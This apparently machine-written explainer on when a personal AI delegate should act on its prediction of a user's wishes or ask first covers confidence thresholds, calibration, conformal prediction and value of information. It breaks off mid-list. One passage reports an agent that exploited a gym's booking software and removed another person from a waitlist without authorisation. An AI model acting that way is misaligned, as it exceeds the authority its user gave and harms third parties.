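# When a personal AI delegate should act on its prediction of what its user wants, and when it should ask

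## The choice a delegate faces

A personal AI delegate is an AI system that takes actions for one person, using what it knows or infers about that person. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for the person to act on, a delegate can send an email, move an appointment or buy a ticket. Current delegates combine a large language model, which interprets the request and picks the next step, with tools for operating a browser, a calendar or a payment form. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, divides delegation into three events: a requester states the task, the agent carries it out, and someone checks the result against the request. Requests rarely contain everything the requester wants, so for each gap the delegate can either act on its prediction of what she wants or interrupt her and ask.

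People already use AI agents a good deal, mostly for everyday tasks. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, between July and October 2025. They counted a query as agentic only when the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application such as email. Of those queries, 55% were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. The ten most common tasks made up 55% of queries, and none was a purchase or a booking, although Comet can do both. Five of the six authors work at Perplexity, and the users were early adopters of a new product, so the percentages may not hold for the wider public.

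### Where the picture of the user comes from

A delegate's user model is what it has stored or inferred about its user's preferences. It draws on explicit instructions ("always an aisle seat"), history (past bookings, payments and messages) and memory (notes the system keeps from earlier conversations). A digital twin is a more ambitious kind of user model, in which a language model receives a person's answers to a long questionnaire, or a record of their past choices, and predicts how that person would answer new questions. The accuracy of those predictions has to be tested.

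*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents from Ohio State University and Apple, shows what a history-based user model has to work with. It builds on an earlier phone simulator, iOSWorld, whose 26 mock apps hold the restaurant reservations, transactions, workouts and ticket orders of an invented person, Jordan Avery. The agent starts with no knowledge of Jordan except a plain-language timeline of 3,051 such events. It then gets requests like "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", which leaves out the restaurant's name, the time and the size of the party. The agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations, but only Jordan can supply the time and the number of guests, because they depend on tomorrow's occasion.

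Every omitted detail in the test is either inferable or ask-only. The average task omits about two details that the agent can infer from the history and 0.89 that it cannot, and 58.5% of the 130 tasks have at least one that the agent must ask about. The researchers wrote the tasks to have such gaps, so these figures don't show how often ordinary requests have them. Wherever Jordan's history gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, the reviewers edited the history until the preference was clear. Real users' histories aren't edited this way, and a delegate will often find evidence that suggests a preference but isn't conclusive.

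People leave out details partly because spelling out every one would take as much effort as doing the task, and partly because they do not know what the agent needs. In the user study *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), many participants, none of whom had used an AI agent before, were unsure how much detail a prompt required, and some wrote very long prompts to keep the agent from going astray. Circumstances can also change after the user gives an instruction, and preferences can change before the delegate notices. The usual restaurant may be full. A traveller who took window seats for years may have switched to the aisle in recent months, so a count of her past flights would give the wrong answer. Ning and colleagues included this case in their test.

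### When a confidence figure is any use

A delegate's confidence is the probability it assigns to its prediction matching what the user would choose. Two properties determine whether the delegate can use that probability to decide between acting and asking, and the probability can easily have one without the other.

Calibration means that, for every level *p*, predictions made with confidence *p* are right with probability *p*. For example, 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, regardless of its average level.

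*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes the extreme case of a system that reports a confidence of 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time. This system has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Its calibration error would be exactly zero, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Comparing it with a second system shows the problem. Suppose two delegates each choose a restaurant 100 times from a long list of candidates.

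| Delegate | Stated confidence | Decisions | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Varying | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Varying | 30% | 50 | 15 |

Both delegates are calibrated, and each is right 60 times. The constant delegate has no reason to ask about one dinner rather than another, so it must ask every time or never, and if it never asks it gets 40 bookings wrong. The varying delegate can make the 50 bookings it is 90% sure of, five of which will be wrong, and ask about the rest. Its coverage (the share of decisions on which it acts without asking) is 50%, and its selective risk (the error rate on those decisions) is 10%.

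Real systems lie between the two. Researchers often measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. For language models answering factual questions, Yona and colleagues find published values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model at 0.71 that was wrong a quarter of the time. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model had to hold back 52% of its correct answers. A delegate would ask its user instead of holding back an answer, so a similar delegate would ask many questions whose answers it had already predicted correctly. These figures are for factual questions, and predicting one person's wishes may be harder or easier.

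Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, stress that an agent can be calibrated on each step of a task and still misjudge its chance of getting the whole task right, because its errors at different steps are correlated. For example, a delegate might book a train, a hotel and a taxi, and get each one right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If every error comes from a misunderstanding that makes all three bookings wrong, such as a mistaken date, it gets all three right 80% of the time.

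### Two trains

A delegate deciding whether to ask needs to consider the stakes and the burden of interrupting its user, as well as its own confidence. The stakes are the loss to the user if the delegate takes the wrong action, and the burden is the time, attention and annoyance that a question causes her. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a single loss function, which the user can set and which covers reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong action.

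For example, a delegate must book its user on either the 07:00 or the 11:00 train, and it is 80% sure that she wants the 11:00. Answering a question would take her 3 minutes, including the time to read it, check her diary, reply and get back to what she was doing. A wrong booking would lose her 10 minutes if she can rebook easily and 60 if she cannot.

The expected loss from acting is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the stakes:

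- if she can rebook easily, 0.20 × 10 = 2 minutes;
- if she cannot, 0.20 × 60 = 12 minutes.

Asking takes 3 minutes whether or not rebooking is easy. So the delegate should book the 11:00 without asking when rebooking is easy and ask first when it is not, even though its prediction and confidence are the same in both cases.

The sum assumes that her answer is right, but she may tap the wrong option or have forgotten that the meeting moved. *CAPTURE* (2026), on how agents can tell a changed preference from a tampered memory, treats asking as a third action beside accepting and rejecting. Asking carries a fixed penalty, in the same units as the loss from an error, and has a fixed chance of returning a wrong answer. The agent should ask when its own chance of error exceeds the penalty plus the chance that the answer is wrong. If the train user's answers are wrong 5% of the time, the expected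 loss from asking is 3.5 minutes when rebooking is easy (3 + 0.05 × 10) and 6 minutes when it is hard (3 + 0.05 × 60). Neither decision changes, but the margin in favor of asking in the hard case shrinks from 9 minutes to 6.

An inaccurate 80% confidence score does more damage. Calibration always holds relative to some set of cases, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* shows that a score that is well calibrated overall can be badly off on part of the set. Say the delegate has booked 200 trips at 80% confidence and got 160 right, so its confidence looks perfectly calibrated. It got 135 of the 150 work trips right, but only 25 of the 50 family trips. Even when rebooking is easy, the true expected loss from acting is 1 minute on a work trip and 5 minutes on a family trip. The delegate should ask about every family trip, but it asks about none because its confidence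 is 80% for all of them.

### Three reasons for asking

A delegate might ask its user for a preference, for permission, or for a fact. A clarifying question seeks a preference, such as whether she would rather take the 07:00 or the 11:00 departure. An approval request asks her to accept or reject an action the delegate has already chosen, such as charging her card for the 11:00. The delegate might also need a fact, such as whether the 11:00 runs on Sundays or whether a passenger can change the ticket without a fee. It is usually better for the delegate to look up a fact than to ask, since the user may have to look it up herself.

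Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, propose a method for deciding whether an agent is missing a user's preference or a fact about the world. At each step, a language model proposes several readings of what the user wants and estimates how likely each next action is under each reading. If the readings lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If they agree but the agent still can't tell which action is right, it consults its tools. The method measures disagreement as the entropy (a measure of spread) of the averaged action probabilities, minus the average entropy within each reading. Suppose four of five readings make the 11:00 nearly certain and the fifth makes the 07:00 nearly certain. The disagreement is then about 0.50 in natural-log units, above the 0.25 cutoff the researchers chose on a separate set of examples, so the agent would ask.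 The rule doesn't include stakes, so the agent would make the same choice whether a mistake wasted ten minutes or sixty.

Li and colleagues sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated shop and airline tasks, and found that the missing information was about the world in 89.1% of cases and about the user in 10.9%. The proportion is probably different for a personal delegate, because an agent handling a shop's orders spends much of its time on records and policies. But one of their examples applies to both. A passenger wants a later flight. One agent asks for the ticket number, which it could have looked up with its tools, and the task stalls. Another looks up the reservation and the list of flights but doesn't ask what "later" means, and books the wrong flight.

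In the train example, whether a question about the user's preference is worth asking depends on whether rebooking is easy. The delegate can find that out itself by reading the fare conditions, and it then knows whether it faces an expected loss of 2 minutes or 12.

Permission is separate from both. Li and colleagues classify a confirmation that policy requires as acting, because by that point the agent has no uncertainty left to resolve. An agent can also know what the user wants but lack authority for the way it goes about getting it. The Indian Express reported that an Australian man set an agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened, and removed a person ahead of him from the list. It understood his goal, but he had never authorised those methods, and predicting more accurately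 which class he wanted would not have given it that authority.

Products differ in when they stop for approval. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an inventory of deployed agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet proceeded on its own once a user had started it. Users differ too. *PrefIx* (2026) distinguishes people who want automatic execution, people who want to confirm a group of related actions once, and people who want to confirm each action. So a delegate also has to learn how often its user wants to be asked.

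### Four views

On the threshold view, the delegate acts when its confidence in its prediction exceeds a set level and otherwise asks. On the value-of-information view, it asks when the expected benefit of having the answer outweighs the burden of asking. On the reversibility view, it takes actions the user can undo and relies on her corrections instead of asking first. On the permission view, it gets the user's permission before it acts, however good its prediction is, either case by case or in advance for a defined class of actions.

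## The case for acting above a confidence threshold

A user can understand a confidence cutoff without knowing how her delegate works. She can check it by counting the mistakes among the bookings the delegate made last month without asking. If there are too many, she raises the cutoff, and if the questions bother her more than the mistakes, she lowers it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method in which the user instead chooses an error rate she will accept. The neural network then rejects enough cases to stay within that rate on the rest, with high probability.

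### Deriving the cutoff

Let *p* be the delegate's confidence, *L* the stakes and *c* the interruption cost. Acting is better than asking when the expected loss from acting, (1 − *p*) × *L*, is smaller than *c*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

In the train example, the cutoff is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70 when rebooking is easy and 1 − 3/60 = 0.95 when it is not. The delegate is 80% confident, so it acts in the first case and asks in the second.

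| Loss from a wrong action | Cutoff for a 3-minute question | What a delegate at 80% should do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0 | Act |
| 10 minutes | 0.70 | Act |
| 15 minutes | 0.80 | Either |
| 30 minutes | 0.90 | Ask |
| 60 minutes | 0.95 | Ask |
| 300 minutes | 0.99 | Ask |

If the user's answers are sometimes wrong, asking is less useful and the cutoff falls by the user's error rate. At a 5% error rate, the two train cutoffs fall to 0.65 and 0.90.

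Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reach the same rule from a scoring scheme for factual questions. For a chosen threshold τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*(1 − τ) − (1 − *p*)τ = *p* − τ if it answers, so answering beats "I don't know" on average only when *p* exceeds τ. The easily rebooked train fits this scheme with τ = 0.70. Compared with asking, a right guess saves the user 3 minutes and a wrong one takes her 7 minutes longer, the same 3 to 7 ratio as 1 − τ to τ.

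The formula assumes that one question settles the matter, a simplification that the value-of-information view drops.

### Do nothing, ask, or act

The idea goes back to work on pattern recognition, where a system assigns each input to a class or rejects it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejection, which is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. That threshold depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection.

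Chow also showed that you can calculate a system's error rate from how often it declines to decide at each cutoff. Suppose that raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.82 makes a delegate ask about another 1% of its decisions. Each of those had about a 19% chance of being wrong, so the share of all decisions it gets wrong falls by about 0.19 percentage points. Adding up such steps from the current cutoff to 1 gives the delegate's error rate without anyone checking its decisions, provided its probabilities are accurate.

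*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) adds asking the user as a third option. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that examined each email its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option has one value if she wants to schedule something and another if she does not, on a scale from 0 to 1. The values below are invented to show the method.

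| | She wants to schedule | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If *p* is the probability that she wants to schedule, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*p* on average, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.2*p*, and acting is worth 0.2 + 0.8*p*. Doing nothing and asking are equal at *p* = 0.375, and asking and acting are equal at about 0.83. So the system should do nothing below 0.375, ask between 0.375 and 0.83, and act above 0.83.

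The lower threshold matters when the user has not asked for anything. For example, a delegate that reads an email about a meeting in Leeds has to decide whether to mention trains at all.

Both thresholds change with her circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar window is worse for her, and cutting its value from 0.2 to 0 raises the upper threshold to about 0.88. If she is in a hurry, going without help is worse, and cutting its value from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the bottom threshold to 0.30. LookOut's users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. For example, if it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the right week in the calendar and left the rest to the user.

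### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Formulas like these give one cutoff for one set of losses. A user who wants to compare delegates, or who doesn't know which cutoff to choose, needs to see results for the whole range of cutoffs. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) provides the standard way to show them, as a curve on which each cutoff is a point. The point gives the system's coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its selective risk, which is its average loss on those cases. Lowering the cutoff moves along the curve towards full coverage, where the system decides every case.

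Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives figures for a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways.

| Cutoff | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.2% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The curve shows how much coverage is possible at each level of acceptable risk. A hospital that would tolerate a 7% error rate could let this system handle 3% of stays and would have to review the other 97% by hand. Curves like this one show when a system can handle almost no cases at a tolerable error rate.

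A perfect ranking by confidence would put every right prediction ahead of every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this ranking as the upper limit on performance. With it, a system that is right on a share *a* of cases could act on that share without error. The hospital system is right on 34.8% of stays, so perfect ranking would let it handle that share without error, but at 23% coverage it got more than a third of the covered stays wrong. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to causes including cases that nobody could predict, a weak model, poor ranking, small samples and changed data. For a delegate, the unpredictable cases include mornings when its user would happily take either train.

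Recalibration usually cannot close the gap. Most methods rescale the confidence scores, turning 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.6, say, but keep the cases in the same order, so the curve does not change. The delegate still needs calibration to choose the right point on the curve, because the formula compares *p* with 1 − *c*/*L*, and an overconfident delegate will act on decisions it should have asked about.

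Some designers set a maximum error rate, such as El-Yaniv and Wiener's example of 2%, instead of weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of a question. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the aim as the greatest possible coverage with selective risk no higher than the target. A maximum error rate is easier to explain to a user than a ratio of harm to burden, but it can let a delegate act on doubtful predictions because its other predictions are more reliable. Suppose a delegate makes 90 decisions at 99.5% confidence and ten at 85%. If it acts on all of them, it expects 1.95 errors in 100, which is within the 2% target. But if a mistake wastes an hour, acting on each of the ten carries an expected loss of 9 minutes, which the delegate could have avoided by asking a 3-minute question.

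El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked when a system could act and never be wrong. Their strategy keeps every hypothesis that fits all the past data and acts only where those hypotheses agree. A delegate following it would list every account of its user's preferences that matches her past bookings, and would book the 11:00 only if she would choose it under every account. With a finite list of possible accounts, the share of decisions it must refer to her shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of past bookings. With an infinite list there may be no useful guarantee, and in the worst case the delegate has to ask about everything. The analysis also makes the unrealistic assumption that she always chooses the same way in the same situation.

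### When the person who takes over can be wrong

The methods described so far include a penalty for passing a rejected case to a person. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), also accounts for that person's mistakes.

A system that reads medical scans can learn when to pass one to a radiologist. Its training data includes the true diagnosis for each scan and the radiologist's own diagnosis. Training adjusts a predictor and a rule for handing over scans together, to minimize the total penalty across all scans. When the system keeps a scan, the penalty is the predictor's error, and when it hands one over, the penalty is the radiologist's error plus a fixed amount for her time.

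The decision to defer then depends on how the machine's confidence compares with the human's accuracy. A system that is 90% sure of a scan should hand it to a radiologist who gets such scans right 99% of the time, if her time costs less than 9% of the loss from an error. It should keep a scan it is only 60% sure of if she gets such scans right at most 55% of the time. Because the predictor and the rule are trained together, the predictor can neglect the scans she will handle and improve on the others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave the method a firmer basis with a training objective that, given enough data, leads to the best pairing of predictor and rule.

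The radiologist can be wrong because the truth about a tumour doesn't depend on her opinion, whereas the user's answer about which train she prefers largely defines what is right. The term for the user's error therefore almost disappears, and the comparison reduces to (1 − *p*) × *L* against *c*, which is the threshold formula again. The user may still make a mistake, such as choosing the 07:00 without knowing that it is a slow train.

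A biopsy can check a radiologist's diagnosis independently, but a delegate can learn a user's preferences only from her choices, answers and corrections. Once it stops asking about some kind of decision, it learns that it was wrong only if she notices and tells it.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of teaching a model to choose between solving a problem itself and delegating it to a stronger model (not a person). A small model that learned from a stronger model's written explanations chose to attempt 82.4% of maths problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But it made the right choice on only 79.0% of problems, because it often attempted the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct choice, reached 87.8%. So a delegate can ask as often as it should and still ask about the wrong decisions. Training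 can also damage the ability the model is learning to assess. Models trained to output only the choice kept, on average, about a third of their original maths performance.

### Prediction sets as a rule for asking

Conformal prediction replaces the single prediction with a set of options, and past cases determine how large the set has to be. Suppose a delegate has a record of the user's choices in 99 past bookings, and the set must contain the right option at least 90% of the time.

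1. For each past booking, it notes the probability it had given to the option she actually chose.
2. It ranks the 99 figures from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cutoff. Say this is 0.22.
3. For a new booking, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.22.
4. If one option remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks her to choose among them.

If the delegate puts 80% on the 11:00 and 15% on the 07:00, only the 11:00 stays in the set, and the delegate books it. If it puts 60% and 35% on them, both stay and it asks. To have the right option in the set 98% of the time, it would use the 98th figure, perhaps 0.10, as the cutoff, and would then ask in the first case too. Unlike a bare threshold, the set also identifies the options to ask her about, here the 07:00 and the 11:00.

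*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to robots. A language model proposed several next steps and gave each a probability, and the conformal cutoff removed the unlikely ones. If one step was left, the robot took it. Otherwise, it asked a person. For example, if the robot was told to put the bowl in the microwave and there were a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, it could ask which one.

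The guarantee requires that new decisions resemble past ones, as if they had all been shuffled together. Much of the later work, which Doku reviews, relaxes that condition or extends the method. Some researchers adjust the cutoff as the data change over time, and *Conformal Risk Control* (2024) bounds losses other than leaving out the right option.

Neither development fixes a problem that Terven and colleagues note: the guarantee covers all cases together and does not bound the error rate among the cases where the system acts. Suppose the right option is missing from 10 sets in 100, and the delegate acts on the 50 bookings whose set has one option. In the worst case, all 10 misses fall among those 50, and the delegate gets 20% of them wrong despite 90% coverage overall.

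### Different stakes for different actions

One criticism of a single cutoff is that it treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a question takes 3 minutes, a cutoff of 0.90 assumes that every mistake wastes half an hour. A delegate with that cutoff will ask about the easily rebooked train at 80% confidence, which wastes a minute on average. It will also go ahead at 92% confidence with a booking whose failure would waste five hours, accepting an expected loss of 24 minutes to avoid a 3-minute question.

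Defenders of the view can answer that the delegate doesn't have to use one cutoff. It can compute one for each action, or group actions into a few classes with a cutoff for each. Separate cutoffs also help when the delegate's confidence is less accurate for some kinds of action than for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that different thresholds for different classes do better. The delegate that was 80% confident about every trip but got half the family trips wrong could leave its cutoff for work trips at 0.70 and set the one for family trips above 0.80, so that it asks about every family trip.

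This reply complicates the rule, because the delegate must now estimate the stakes as well as the preference. If it mistakes the hard-to-rebook train for the easy one, it will act at 80% confidence and expose the user to an expected loss of 12 minutes.

It is also hard to check whether a delegate meets a high cutoff. If a mistake would waste five hours of the user's time, the delegate should be 99% sure before it acts. But a user might make only 20 such decisions a year, and a delegate that is right just 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, so a year without mistakes would be weak evidence that it meets the cutoff. Asking about all 20 would take her an hour, far less than she would lose to one mistake. The threshold rule therefore works best for frequent, low-stakes decisions, where there are enough errors to measure the delegate's accuracy and each one does little harm.

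### A cutoff tuned on one task

Terven and colleagues tested whether calibration carries over from one set of short factual questions to another. They trained a second model, a selector, to predict whether a language model's answers were right, and calibrated it on 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, averaged over cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector let the model answer 30.9% of questions with a 14.5% error rate. Using its own calibrated confidence, the model answered 20.2% with a 23.0% error rate.

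They then applied the selector unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. A cutoff of 0.65 should allow at most 35% errors, but 45.7% of the released answers were wrong. The average score was slightly below zero, so answering nothing would have scored better. The automatic grading was too strict, though, and a partial human check brought the score close enough to zero that the loss may not be real. The selector still had a 0.79 chance of ranking a right NQ-Open answer above a wrong one, compared with 0.65 for the original confidence, but this better ranking did not put the cutoff in the right place.

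Evidence on agents is another reason to be cautious about the source of the confidence. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline based only on the number of steps taken.

A delegate can start each new kind of task by asking the user about every decision. This takes a predictable amount of the user's time, and the answers give the delegate the data it needs to set its confidence threshold for that task. Good results on restaurant bookings would not justify choosing birthday presents without asking. The delegate would also have to keep asking occasionally about decisions it was sure of, because otherwise it could not tell when its confidence in that kind of decision had stopped being accurate.

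### When asking more does not help

Doku identifies the conditions under which a more cautious delegate makes better decisions when it acts. The accuracy above a low confidence cutoff is a weighted average of the accuracy above a higher cutoff and the accuracy in the band between them. Raising the cutoff therefore never reduces accuracy if, and only if, no band is more accurate than the cases above it. Doku calls a band that is more accurate than the cases above it an inversion zone. There are no inversion zones if cases with higher confidence are never less likely to be right than cases with lower confidence, though this condition is stricter than necessary. The mathematics is simple, as Doku says, and the paper's main contribution is an account of when the conditions fail.

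That account distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data, such as a new user with no history, from uncertainty caused by a change the data does not capture, such as a shift in taste. Doku tested both kinds on MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings. The system predicted ratings, and its confidence depended on how many ratings it had seen for the user or the film. Doku then withheld the least confident predictions and measured the typical error of the rest. Doku compared this system with an ensemble of five models, using their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty.

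| Predictions withheld | New users, by rating count | Later ratings, by rating count | Later ratings, by ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For new users, withholding more predictions always helped. For ratings made later than the training data, withholding up to 10% helped, but withholding more made results worse, because the count doesn't identify users whose taste has changed. Doku also refitted the cutoffs on the most recent 5,000 ratings, but this did no better than keeping the original ones, because a new cutoff can't correct a wrong ranking. The ensemble did better because it measured something else, though its error also rose slightly at one step.

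The hospital data and three online shopping and advertising datasets showed no inversions once the confidence came from a fitted model. Hand-set weights had produced an inversion on one of the advertising datasets, and a simple regression on the same features removed it. The evidence that drift causes the failure comes mainly from the one film dataset, where the differences are small. Doku also ran no live experiment.

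Doku measured the error rate on the decisions the system keeps, which can rise for a delegate even as its total number of mistakes falls. A delegate that raises its cutoff acts on a subset of the decisions it would have acted on before, so its total number of mistakes cannot rise as long as the user answers its questions correctly. But it can waste her time with questions that prevent few mistakes. Suppose it makes 100 decisions. Of the 60 above 0.9 confidence, 51 are right, and of the 40 between 0.8 and 0.9, 39 are right. With a cutoff of 0.8, it makes 10 mistakes. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 means asking her 40 questions, which takes two hours and prevents one mistake, while the error rate on the decisions it still makes alone rises from 10% to 15%.

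The delegate can look for this pattern in its own records by sorting recent decisions into confidence bands and comparing each band with those above it. But one person's records are short. With 20 decisions in each band, a difference between one mistake and three could easily be chance.

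## The case for weighing each question's value against its cost

The threshold formula assumes that one question will settle what the user wants, but some questions only change the probabilities, and others are irrelevant to the choice. Under the value-of-information view, the delegate therefore scores each possible question by how much the answer would improve its action on average.

The idea comes from statistics, where a researcher has to decide whether another sample is worth collecting. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, first published in 1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer used probability and utility (a number for how good an outcome is) to analyse the economics of such sampling problems. In a 1966 paper, Ronald Howard worked out how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. The answer is the difference between the company's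 expected profit with the information and without it.

### What an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to agents that run on language models. The agent's belief, *b*, is a list of possible wishes with a probability for each. *U*(*θ*, *a*) is the utility of action *a* if the user's wish is *θ*. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best available action:

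*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(*θ*) × *U*(*θ*, *a*)

A question *q* can have several answers, and each answer *y* would change the belief to a new one, *b<sub>y</sub>*. The value of acting after the answer is the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each is:

*V*<sub>post</sub>(*b*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × *V*(*b<sub>y</sub>*)

The value of information is the difference, and subtracting the interruption cost *c* gives the net value of the question:

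net value = *V*<sub>post</sub>(*b*, *q*) − *V*(*b*) − *c*

This value is never negative before *c* is subtracted, because the delegate can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. In the train example, where utility is minus the minutes wasted, a full answer removes the whole expected loss from acting. Its value is therefore 12 minutes when rebooking is hard and 2 when it is easy. Subtracting the 3 minutes the question takes leaves net values of 9 and −1.

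This matches the threshold formula, as it must when there is only one question and its answer removes all the relevant uncertainty. The two rules can give different results when the delegate has other questions to choose from. Suppose it could also ask "Will you be there all day?", which she can answer in half a minute without opening her diary. The calculation for the easily rebooked train is as follows.

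1. List the possible wishes and weight them: 20% for the 07:00 and 80% for the 11:00.
2. Find the best action now. It is the 11:00, with an expected loss of 2 minutes.
3. Propose some questions. Here they are "Which train?" and "Will you be there all day?"
4. Simulate the answers. Say she would answer "yes, all day" 95% of the time if she wanted the 07:00 and 5% of the time if she wanted the 11:00. The chance of a "yes" is then 23% (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05).
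5. Update the belief for each answer. After a "yes" the 07:00 has an 83% chance of being right, and after a "no" it has about 1%.
6. Find the best action after each answer. The delegate would book the 07:00 after a "yes" and the 11:00 after a "no", and would be wrong 5% of the time overall, for an expected loss of half a minute.
7. Subtract. The question is worth 1.5 minutes and takes half a minute, so its net value is 1 minute.
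8. Ask the question with the highest net value, if that is above zero. Use her real answer to update the belief, and start again. If no question has a positive net value, act.

| Question | Time it takes her | Net value, easy rebooking | Net value, hard rebooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which train? | 3 minutes | −1 | 9 |
| Will you be there all day? | 0.5 minutes | 1 | 8.5 |

A threshold delegate using the 0.70 cutoff from the 3-minute question books the 11:00 without asking. A value-of-information delegate finds and asks the less burdensome question. When rebooking is hard, it asks her directly.

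In Dong and colleagues' version, a language model assigns a probability to each possible wish, proposes a few questions, and predicts how a user with each wish would answer. It then re-estimates the probabilities with each imagined answer added to the conversation. The questions must be yes/no or multiple-choice because the calculation sums over a finite list of answers.

### Why less uncertainty is not always better

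A rival approach picks the question that most reduces uncertainty. The usual measure is information gain, the expected fall in entropy, in bits. Settling a question with two equally likely answers yields one bit, or less if one answer is more likely than the other. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a related score, which is how much a question and its answer raise the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal.

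Information gain does not depend on what the delegate will do with the answer. The table assumes that each question settles its matter completely.

| What the question settles | Odds | Bits | Loss if the delegate guesses wrong | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she will read or sleep on the train | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| The 07:00 or the 11:00, rebooking hard | 80/20 | 0.72 | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
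| Aisle or window seat | 80/20 | 0.72 | 2 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| Whether she meant this Friday or next | 95/5 | 0.29 | 300 minutes | 15 minutes |

A delegate that maximises bits of information asks first about reading and sleeping, even though the answer doesn't affect the booking. It ranks the two 80/20 questions equally, although one is worth 30 times as much as the other, and it asks the most valuable question last. A value-of-information delegate that counts each question as a loss of 3 minutes asks about Friday and the train and makes its best guess about the seat.

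Supporters of information gain can have the delegate count only uncertainty about which booking to make, so that the question about reading gets a score of zero. The rule by Li and colleagues, under which the delegate asks when different interpretations of the request lead to different actions, also excludes such questions. But counting only this uncertainty still doesn't distinguish a 2-minute mistake from a 60-minute one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize information gain for ignoring both the reward from the eventual action and the varying burden of questions.

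Information gain has the advantage that a delegate can compute it from probabilities alone, without estimating how much the user would lose from each mistake. If all mistakes are about equally bad and every question bears on the action, a delegate using it will usually choose sensibly.

### Games, diagnoses, flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule in four domains with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

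- In an animal-guessing game, the agent identified one of 100 animals by asking yes/no questions. A right answer earned 1 point.
- In medical diagnosis, it chose among 15 conditions, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients. A right answer earned 10 points.
- In flight recommendation, it saw which flight a user had picked in each of five past rounds, and then had to predict which of three new flights the user would choose. Each flight had eight features, such as price, stops and airline, and a hidden set of preferences determined the user's choices.
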